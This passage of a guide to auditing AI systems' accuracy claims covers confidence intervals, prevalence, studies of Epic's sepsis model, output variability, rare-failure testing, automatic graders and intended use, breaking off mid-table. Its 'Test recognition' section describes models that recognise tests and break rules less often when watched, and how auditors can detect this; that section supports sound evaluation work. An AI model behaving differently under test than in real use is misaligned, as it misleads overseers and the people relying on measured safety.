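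The simpler approximation behind the Workado and Tamarind intervals works well for large tests but badly for small ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against using it for language model tests with fewer than a few hundred cases, and includes a 20-question test as one example. If a model answered all 20 questions correctly, the simple formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never fail, while Wilson's method would give 84% to 100%.

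Both methods assume that the cases are independent. If the 400 emails come from 100 conversations of four emails each, a tool that misreads the first email in a conversation is likely to misread the rest, so the auditor has less information than 400 independent emails would provide. A standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each group and r is how strongly results within a group are correlated, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, the 400 emails provide only as much information as 160 independent ones. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) brought corrections for grouped questions to language model testing, where developers often publish scores without an interval.

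Comparisons between models need the same care. A card might list a two-point improvement over the old version, but *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such calculations, warns that a gap this size is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions. Very small tests can detect only large differences. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test for language models, *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) puts the smallest detectable difference at about 6.6 points for 50 randomly chosen questions and 4.4 points for 100.

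### How prevalence changes the meaning of a figure

A hospital considering an alarm for some illness might read in a brochure that 89% of its alarms are right. Doctors call this share the *positive predictive value*. It depends on the alarm's sensitivity and specificity, and also on *prevalence*, the share of patients who have the illness:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

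Here is what happens to an alarm with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity when 1,000 patients pass through:

| Patients with the illness | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 400 | 50 | 89% |
| 70 (7%) | 56 | 93 | 38% |
| 30 (3%) | 24 | 97 | 20% |

The alarm is equally good in all three rows. If the developer tested it on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the 89% figure is correct, but in a ward where 7% of patients are sick, most alarms will be false. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI tools for detecting sepsis, lists prevalence and dataset balancing among the features that strongly affect reported results.

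An auditor can often correct for this without a new test by calculating predictive values from the documented sensitivity and specificity and the local prevalence. This works only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same elsewhere. They may not, because a hospital where the illness is more common often has sicker patients in general, and healthy-looking patients are easier to rule out.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

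Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. Epic Systems, a company whose software many US hospitals use for patient records, released a model in 2018 that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. The model's information sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospitalizations there. They found an AUC of 0.63.

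Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). With the alarm set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), even though it raised alarms for 18% of all hospitalizations. Only 12% of the alarms were correct, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), described the model as "63% effective at detecting sepsis early". That figure is the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, not the share of sepsis cases it detects, which was 33%.

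Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do first. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

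The point about the threshold is weak. A score of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases. The choice of threshold also can't explain an AUC of 0.63, because the AUC covers all thresholds. The point about tuning deserves more attention. If a hospital skips tuning that the vendor's instructions require, it has tested the product under conditions the documents don't cover.

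### The dispute over what counts as sepsis

The larger disagreement was over which patients had sepsis and when it began. Epic had identified sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare, the US public health insurer, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that hospitals bill inconsistently and clinicians miss some cases, so Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. But he also said that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", because the two sides had defined sepsis and its timing differently.

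A later study shows how much timing alone can matter. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested the same model on 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations and calculated its results three times, each time with a different cut-off for the scores that counted:

| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Share of alarms that were right |
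|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Under the strictest rule, the model performed slightly worse than chance. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed antibiotics could push the score up. The model would then "predict" what the doctor already suspected. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the model also has fewer test results early in a stay.

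*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model's first version and found an AUC of 0.65, so Michigan's result was not an exception. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compares nine hospitals and reports worse results at those with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions at once.

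None of these studies shows that Epic made up its figure. An auditor could reasonably conclude that 0.76 to 0.83 may accurately report the result of Epic's own test, but that a hospital reading it as a promise of early warning would have been badly misled. To check whether the figure matches Epic's test, the auditor would need Epic's original data or its exact definition.

### What studies of the revised model found

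Epic released a second version in 2022, trained on Sepsis-3 instead of the old definition. Sepsis-3 is a widely used research definition that combines signs of organ failure with a suspected infection. Hospitals can retrain this version on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

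In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. Wong and Singh had also worked on the critical 2021 study. Epic's figure for the new version was an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with two Epic employees as the source for that range. An auditor should get such a figure in writing before testing it.

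| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the alarm catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic's documented range was fairly accurate this time, with Michigan scoring just below it and two systems clearly above. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site. This may be partly because Epic and the researchers now mostly agree on how to define sepsis, although Epic also changed the model itself. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians first acted on a suspicion of sepsis, the AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

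The other rows are less reassuring for a hospital. A threshold of 37 would catch 60% of cases at Emory but fewer at Michigan, where the threshold has to be 14 to catch the same share. Prevalence doesn't fully explain the differences between hospitals. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, yet a larger share of its alarms were correct because the model flagged far fewer patients without sepsis.

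The last row reflects Epic's recommendation to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that time. From those patients' point of view, the model missed them, and counting them as missed lowers its sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to about 42%. An auditor should ask how many cases a test excluded and what happens to such patients in practice.

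The alarms were live in all four systems, so they may have influenced the outcomes used to test them. An alarm may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so they could help the alarm count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out this effect. A hospital can avoid it by first running the model with the scores hidden from staff.

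Dutta and colleagues did this at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States, then scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 for the definition used in public health surveillance, 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.94 for the one used in hospital quality reports, so a vendor with those results could choose which figure to advertise.

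The way researchers count predictions can matter even more. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, silently tested the version without local retraining on 31,951 hospitalizations in the Boston area. They counted in two ways:

- Per patient, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of alarms were right.
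- Per prediction, they checked at every hour of a stay whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUC was 0.62, and about 4% of alarms were right, or 24 false alarms for each correct one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. Patients without sepsis typically left after about five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. The second method also depends on choices, such as the eight-hour window. Other teams that counted individual predictions reported much higher AUCs, between 0.75 and 0.86 over four hours in Wong and colleagues' study and 0.84 over eight hours in Dutta and colleagues'. Those teams tested locally trained versions and counted differently, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the model. A hospital that wants to know whether a patient needs watching might prefer the first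 figure, while nurses who have to answer each alarm will care more about the second.

The studies measured how accurate the predictions were, not whether using them saved lives. Wong and colleagues note that their study was not designed to show whether the model reduces deaths, and an auditor can't show this by confirming the model's AUC either.

### Subgroups and easy cases

An overall performance figure can be high even when a tool performs poorly for the people who most need it. In Dutta and colleagues' study, 68% of visits were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted. Most of these patients were unlikely to have sepsis, so a model could easily rank them low. The AUC was 0.89 across all visits but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. An auditor should test the tool on the patients for whom staff will rely on it, even if the documents give only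 the overall figure.

Age had a similar effect in Tuttle and colleagues' results. The overall AUC was 0.86, but for patients over 69 it was 0.75, and the model raised false alarms for about a third of the patients in that group who didn't have sepsis. More than half of all sepsis cases were in this age group. The overall AUC was probably higher in part because it includes comparisons between 80-year-olds and 20-year-olds, who can be ranked by age alone.

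Estimates for small groups need wide intervals. Among patients under 34, the model caught only 35% of the 54 sepsis cases, with an interval of about 24% to 49%. When a group has even fewer cases, published intervals can be misleading. Dutta and colleagues' data included 1,397 admissions through obstetrics, with a single sepsis case under the surveillance definition. The AUC for this group was 0.04, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.05. Both the low AUC and the narrow interval reflect how the model ranked that one patient. Resampling the data can't show how much the AUC would vary with a different sepsis patient, because the data included no others.

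The auditor should name the subgroups in advance and check that each has enough positive cases. An auditor who checks 20 subgroups should expect about one 95% interval to miss the true value by chance, so a surprising result in one subgroup is worth repeating on new cases before reporting it.

### Causes to rule out before calling a claim false

If the measured figure still differs from the documented one, the auditor should check the other explanations, starting with their own mistakes.

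1. The auditor's test went wrong. Have a second person relabel a sample of the apparent errors, and check that the files reached the system intact.
2. The auditor tested a different version or used different settings. Compare the identifiers, hashes and thresholds with those behind the documented figure.
3. The figures measure different things, such as accuracy and sensitivity, or results per patient and per prediction. Recalculate both from the raw counts.
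4. Chance explains the gap. Calculate the interval, correct it for grouped cases, and include the uncertainty in the developer's result if the claim only reports a past test.
5. The operator skipped a step that the instructions require, such as local tuning. In that case the finding concerns the operator, and the vendor's claim remains untested.
6. The developer and the auditor define the correct answer differently. Score the same outputs under both definitions. If the vendor's definition restores the figure but the documents never mention it, the auditor can report the claim as misleading.
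7. The cases differ in difficulty, prevalence or exclusions. Reweight the results to match the developer's mix. If this closes the gap, check whether the documents offer the system for the auditor's kind of case, because if they do, the vendor still owes its customers a figure for it.
8. Conditions have changed since the developer's test. Run the system on older cases from the same place, if records exist, and see whether it did better then.
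9. The developer's test was flawed, for example because it included training cases. The typical sign is a system that reproduces the documented figure on the original data but falls short on fresh data of the same kind. This explains how an honest developer arrived at the number, but customers who expect that accuracy won't get it, so the auditor should report the claim as wrong.

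## Testing systems that answer differently each time

An email tool that sorts messages into "urgent" or "routine" normally gives one result per message, which an auditor can mark right or wrong. Tamarind's summaries are harder to score because they can differ each time the same CV is uploaded. Suppose an auditor uploads a CV five times, and four summaries are accurate but one credits the applicant with a master's degree she never mentioned. According to the model card, summaries mention only qualifications that the applicant has stated. An auditor who uploaded the CV only once would probably have missed the error.

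### Where the variation comes from

Most of the variation comes from sampling. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random. A setting called the *temperature*, T, controls how often less likely tokens are chosen. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the model gives "nurse" a 60% chance and "carer" 40%, a temperature of 1 keeps those chances, while a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 69% and 31%. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token.

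A temperature of zero should produce the same answer every time, but on commercial services it often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it does the subtraction first, the result is 0.1. Inside a language model, the order of the additions can depend on how many requests the server is processing together, which varies with other customers' use. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

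Thinking Machines, an AI company, sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the server's load, and all 1,000 responses were identical. A job that took 26 seconds with the ordinary software took 42 seconds with the best fixed version.

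Such differences may be harmless. Both descriptions of Feynman's birthplace, for example, are true. But the server's load affects the answers, so the auditor should spread repeated tests over time. Fifty uploads in one quiet minute at night could make the system look more consistent than fifty spread over a working day would.

Some systems search the web or a database before answering, and what they find can change between runs. If a council's chatbot gives new opening hours for the library, the model may have made a mistake, or somebody may have edited the library's page. The auditor can save the retrieved pages with each answer and rerun the model on the saved copies. Any remaining variation comes from the model or its server. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses a related design. It repeats the same prompts across search settings and runs, then estimates the effect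 of search separately with a statistical model.

AI agents add another source of variation, because the result of each step becomes the input for the next. An agent that opens a different search result at step two may be working on a different problem by step ten. Websites can also time out, and databases can return columns in a different order. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of faults such as timeouts by causing them deliberately and dividing the agent's accuracy under them by its normal accuracy. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% when its tools fail scores 0.75. They use the same ratio for changes in data formats and reworded instructions.

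### What repetition reveals

An average score hides whether a system's mistakes are spread evenly or always fall on the same questions. Here are two systems that both average 90%:

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a right answer | 90% on every question | 100% on nine questions in ten, 0% on the tenth |
| Average score | 90% | 90% |
| Questions right in all five runs | 59% | 90% |
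| Questions right in at least one of five runs | Over 99.9% | 90% |

The 59% is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times. A single run of the test can't distinguish the two systems, but five runs can.

Rabanser and colleagues turn this difference into a consistency score. If p is the share of runs in which the system succeeds at a task, the task's consistency is (2p − 1)², and the system's score is the average over all tasks. A task the system always completes or always fails scores 1, and one it completes half the time scores 0. The first system in the table scores 0.64 and the second scores 1. Using few runs makes a system look more consistent than it is. With five runs per task, the first system would score about 0.71 on average, and with one run every system scores 1. An auditor therefore shouldn't compare scores from different numbers of runs.

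A more consistent system isn't always better. If Tamarind's summaries are wrong for every two-column CV, the same applicants lose out however many times their files are uploaded, but an auditor can spot the pattern and the vendor can fix it. If the errors are random, a recruiter who generates a second summary may notice the contradiction, but nobody can tell in advance which applicants need one.

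Tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between runs and between questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published statistical guidance on AI evaluations, AI 800-3, in February 2026. NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of language models averaged about 83%. One set contains word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent from run to run on each table question than on each logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions.

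Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. Princeton researchers sent these findings to NIST when it asked for comments on AI 800-2, a draft on how to run automated tests. Their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends that evaluators treat reliability as a separate goal from accuracy. That seems right for an auditor, because a model card can correctly report average performance while customers assume the system performs that well every time.

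### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, measures how much the best models' scores fall when they have to answer consistently. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Under the strictest scoring, a model passes a family only if it solves all four variants across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

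The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strict score, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%. All five reached 100% on the lenient score, which credits success in any of several tries, so they evidently could solve these problems but sometimes failed to. Weaker models had much wider gaps between the lenient and strict scores, up to 80 points.

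The initial questions were easy, but Kelly and colleagues kept one only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The leading models would therefore probably do better on everyday questions picked at random. Visual perception also accounted for 73% of wrong answers, so Tamarind's auditor couldn't take 86% as an estimate for a system that reads text. The auditor could still copy the design by writing four versions of each test CV, with the same facts in a different layout or order, and uploading each one several times.

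Consistency matters even more for agents. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time would finish a 23-step task less than half the time, assuming its errors are independent and it never recovers from one.

### Why more runs cannot replace more questions

Repeating questions is cheap, because the auditor already has the correct answers. But it reduces only part of the uncertainty in an average score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which the previous section cited for grouped questions, also gives a formula for repeated ones. With N independent questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

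variance = (V + W/K) / N

V measures how much the system's chance of success differs from question to question. W measures how much its results vary when the same question is repeated. For right-or-wrong answers, W is the average of p(1 − p) across questions, where p is the chance of success on a given question. Increasing K, the number of runs per question, reduces only the W/K term, while adding questions reduces the contributions of both V and W.

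For the system with a 90% chance on every question, V is 0 and W is 0.09. With 100 questions and one run, the 95% margin is about 6 points either way, and five runs reduce it to 2.6 points. For the system that always gets the same questions right, V is 0.09 and W is 0, so the margin stays at about 6 points however many times the auditor repeats the test.

Most systems fall somewhere in between. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through a case in which the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which makes V 1/12 and W 1/6. The margins come out like this:

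| Questions | Runs of each | Answers to grade | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ± 9.8 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ± 6.2 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ± 5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ± 3.1 points |

With 1,000 answers in total, asking new questions gives half the margin of error that repeating questions would. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent, so an auditor who does repeat questions should first average the runs for each question and then calculate the confidence interval from those averages.

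Lowering the temperature is a poor way to remove the variation. At a temperature of zero, a system may always be right on a yes-or-no question that it previously answered correctly 70% of the time, and always wrong on one that it answered correctly 40% of the time. The answers vary less between runs, but V rises and the average may change. The auditor would also be testing a setting that the council doesn't use.

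How much repetition helps depends on the claim. NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* (performance on a fixed set of questions) from *generalized accuracy* (performance on the wider population of similar questions). An auditor rerunning a developer's test uses the same questions, so they can ignore V, the variation between questions, and enough runs will show whether the reported score holds. A buyer who wants to know how the model will do on next month's emails needs generalized accuracy, so all of V adds to the uncertainty.

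Many evaluators don't specify whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. NIST found that the usual formula, which divides the spread of scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also tried a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each language model. On results from 22 language models, it produced narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the usual formula did. But it needs more assumptions, and an auditor who has tested one system on 100 questions has little data to check them.

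Repeated runs are most useful for comparing two systems on the same questions, such as an archived copy of a model and the live one. A question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, so much of the variation between questions cancels out, and most of what remains is variation between repeated answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the evaluator treats the scores as unrelated, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging several answers to each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

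Testing an agent on more questions may not be enough to make the results reliable. An agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 31,000 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, rankings of complete agents had a reliability of 0.94 or more, but rankings of the models regardless of scaffold had a reliability of between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because the evaluators had tried too few scaffolds.

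An agent's score in a system card applies to the model running in the scaffold the developer used. If the council's supplier has put the same model into its own scaffold, the auditor has to test that combination.

### Rare failures and the Pieces case

Some documents promise that a serious error almost never happens. An auditor can test such a promise with the same calculation as in the comparison of Tamarind's live and archived scores, where 300 matching results supported a limit of about 1%. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% limit on the failure rate is about 3/n:

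| Trials without a failure | What the result supports |
|---|---|
| 300 | Below about 1% |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Below about 0.01% |
| 300,000 | Below about 0.001% |

The trials have to be independent. If the auditor uploads one CV 300 times without a failure, the 1% limit on the failure rate applies only to that CV.

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records, made a claim that belongs in the bottom row. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the software, and the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. A hallucination is an incorrect or misleading output. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in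 100,000, which is the same number.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and called the figures "likely inaccurate", Healthcare Dive reported. The two sides settled in 2024 without establishing the true hallucination rate. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company denies wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately.

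An auditor hired to substantiate the figure would first have to establish what the 0.001% is a percentage of. If Pieces counted summaries, a rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would mean about 54 bad summaries among the 5.4 million. If it counted sentences, and a typical summary had 20 of them, up to 1 summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error, or about 1,080 in total. The auditor would also need written definitions of "critical" and "severe", with examples, before anyone looked at a summary.

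Someone then has to check the summaries against the patients' records. To support a severe-error rate "below 0.001%" per summary, the auditor needs about 300,000 summaries with no severe error. At five minutes each, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years' work for one person. If the readers notice only 80% of severe errors, the auditor needs 375,000 summaries. If they find a single severe error, the auditor needs about 474,000, even if the readers miss nothing.

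A smaller audit can still contradict the claim. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 summaries would have only a 3% chance of containing a severe error. Finding one would therefore be good evidence against the advertised rate, and finding two would be very strong evidence. If the auditor finds none, the result supports only the conclusion that the rate is below about 0.1%, a limit a hundred times higher than the rate Pieces advertised. The audit would then have neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. A vendor with better evidence should be able to show its sample size, definitions and review procedure, and an auditor should ask for those before reading any summaries.

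### Correcting for an automatic grader's mistakes

Reading the answers takes a long time, so evaluators often have a language model grade them. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, mentions this practice in its description of automated evaluation. The grader makes mistakes too, but an auditor can measure its error rates and correct for them.

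Suppose Tamarind's auditor generates 2,000 summaries from different applications and has a grader flag those that mention a qualification the applicant didn't state. It flags 180, or 9%. To find out how far to trust this, the auditor also runs the grader on 300 Tamarind summaries that two people have already checked, of which 100 are faulty and 200 sound. The grader flags 90 of the faulty ones and 8 of the sound ones. Its sensitivity is therefore 90%, and its false alarm rate is 4%. The corrected rate is

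true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false alarm rate)

which here is (0.09 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 5.8%. That would be 116 faulty summaries. The grader would catch about 105 of them and wrongly flag about 75 sound ones, which adds up to the 180 flags.

The size of the human-checked sample limits how accurate the correction can be. With 8 false alarms in 200, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate is roughly 2% to 8%. At the lower end the corrected rate would be about 8%, and at the upper end less than 2%. Grading another 10,000 summaries automatically would not narrow this interval, so the auditor should spend the money on more human checks.

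The formula also assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on the checked sample as on the rest. This may not hold if the checked summaries came from an older version or contained unusually obvious errors. It is safer to have people check a random sample of the summaries under test. If the grader flags 40 of 400 randomly chosen summaries and people find 28 of the same 400 faulty, the grader is overcounting by 3 percentage points. The auditor can subtract 3 points from the overall 9% and report 6%, with an interval that reflects the size of the human-checked sample.

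When failures are very rare, a grader's false alarms outnumber the real errors. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of error-free summaries would produce about 300 false alarms in 300,000 summaries, against perhaps three real errors if Pieces' figure were true. People can check 300 flags in a few days. Errors the grader missed are harder to find because they are scattered among the remaining 299,700 summaries. The auditor can estimate what share of errors the grader misses by planting known ones, provided they resemble the errors the system makes.

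Human graders can also be inconsistent. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites computing education research in which 28 graders using the same marking scheme barely agreed with each other, or with their own earlier marks when they marked the same work again. Checking whether a CV mentions a degree is easier than marking an essay or a program, but it still needs two independent checkers, as labelling the emails did.

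### Test recognition

All the calculations so far assume that the system works the same way in a test as in ordinary use. A score like OxRec does, because it depends only on the 13 answers entered. A large language model may not, because test scenarios often contain clues, such as invented company names or an unusually obvious opportunity to break the rules, and the model may produce more careful output when its input looks like a test.

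Developers of the leading language models now report in some system cards how often a model mentions, in its answers or written reasoning, that it may be in a test. The reported share may understate how many tests the model recognised, because a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. A high share also does not by itself show that the model can distinguish tests from real use, since it may raise the possibility in every unusual conversation, including real ones. How much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test matters more, but is much harder to measure.

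More samples don't help. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks but recognises 80% of the auditor's tests and never breaks the rule in those. The auditor will measure a rate of about 1%. With 1,000 tests, the 95% interval would be around 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100,000, it would narrow to between 0.94% and 1.06%, and the true figure of 5% would be further outside it than ever. In statistical terms,

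expected squared error = bias² + variance/n

where n is the number of independent tests. A larger n shrinks the second term and leaves the bias alone. The same goes for rare failures. If the agent recognises every test, 300,000 clean results support a limit on its failure rate in tests and no limit at all on its failure rate in real work.

To reduce the bias, the auditor has to change the tests, and real work is usually the best material. With the operator's permission, the auditor can take past tasks from the logs, remove personal details without leaving odd gaps, and submit the tasks through an ordinary account at ordinary times. The auditor can then run each task in two versions, one as natural as possible and one with obvious signs of a test. If the agent breaks the rule in 4% of the natural versions and 1% of the obvious ones, its behaviour depends on the signs of a test, and the 1%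 is not a fair estimate for real use. Matching rates are somewhat reassuring, but the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

The auditor can also look for the same failure in logs of ordinary use. If the failure rate were 5% in the logs and 1% in the tests, and the auditor had ruled out a difference in the tasks, that would be a strong reason to distrust the tests. Logs are less useful for finding failures that leave no visible trace, such as a summary that omits an applicant's best qualification, unless someone checks the original file.

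## Checking actual use against intended use

Tamarind's vendor describes it as a tool for office and administrative jobs, with a recruiter making the final decision. If the council also uses it to screen lifeguards, or its recruiters rely only on the score, the vendor's test results could all be correct without showing how those applicants fare. The auditor therefore has to find out who uses the system, on whom and for what, and compare that with the documents.

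### The parts of an intended-use statement

Vendors often squeeze the intended use into a sentence or two. An auditor can split it into six parts and look for separate evidence on each:

| Part | What Tamarind's documents specify | Evidence of what happens |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Recruiters who have taken the vendor's course | Account list, attendance records |
| People affected | Applicants for office and administrative jobs | Job titles in the logs |
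| Setting | First screening of written applications | Logs, links to other software |
| Decision | Whom to interview | Personnel files that mention a score |
| Human role | A recruiter reads every application before rejection | Observation, planted errors |
| Excluded uses | Promotion and dismissal | Interviews, accounts in other departments |

Few vendors fill in every row. Galdon Clavell suggests questions that help fill in the empty ones, such as whether the developers have grouped potential users into categories and whether they have set requirements for the people who supervise the system and interpret its results. She also asks about secondary uses and their legal grounds.

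### Misuse and off-label use in law

Under the AI Act, the provider's statements determine the intended purpose. The Act also defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks of both (Article 9) and warn deployers about them in the instructions (Article 13). Deployers must follow those instructions (Article 26).

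Screening lifeguards with Tamarind looks like foreseeable misuse, since a council that has bought a tool for some of its vacancies will be tempted to use it for the rest. The vendor should have warned against this, and the council would be breaching the instructions. But if the vendor's brochure offers the tool "for every role", the vendor can hardly call this misuse. Using the scores in decisions about staff parking permits would be harder to foresee, and the council would bear most of the responsibility.

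Under Article 25, a deployer that gives an ordinary system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, perhaps without realising it. For example, a council that starts ranking job applicants with a general chatbot could have to produce a technical file for regulators. For hiring, these duties start in December 2027.

US law on medical devices divides the responsibility differently. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, including much of the software that reads scans or predicts illness. Its regulation on intended uses, 21 CFR 801.4, defines them by the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, sales talk and the design of the product. Under a 2021 amendment, a company isn't treated as intending a new use merely because it knows that doctors use its device that way.

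Doctors may generally use a legally marketed device on patients or conditions that its labelling does not cover, a practice known as off-label use. The manufacturer usually needs a new clearance or approval before it can market the device for that purpose. So a hospital may be acting lawfully when it runs an adult scan-reading tool on teenagers, even though the company might break the law by advertising it for them. The same departure from the documents may be a breach at a European council but not at an American hospital. In either case, the documented accuracy was measured on a different group from the people the system is now used on.

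### Sampling real cases

The auditor can compare the documents with practice in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of logged cases. The period should be long enough to include seasonal work, because a sample of Tamarind's winter cases would contain few lifeguards.
2. Read the training material, the contracts and the interface. If the menu of job types includes "leisure and sport", somebody probably set Tamarind up for lifeguards on purpose.
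3. Interview users and watch them work. It helps to ask a recruiter to go through her last three cases, because people who are asked how they usually work tend to recite the procedure.
4. Classify each sampled case as inside the documented use, outside it, or not covered by the documents. Two people should do this separately and compare their answers.
5. Test the system's performance in the uses found outside.

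Suppose the council receives 6,000 applications a year and the auditor samples 200. The vendor's card covers office and administrative jobs but doesn't indicate whether those include unpaid internships.

| Classification | Cases | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
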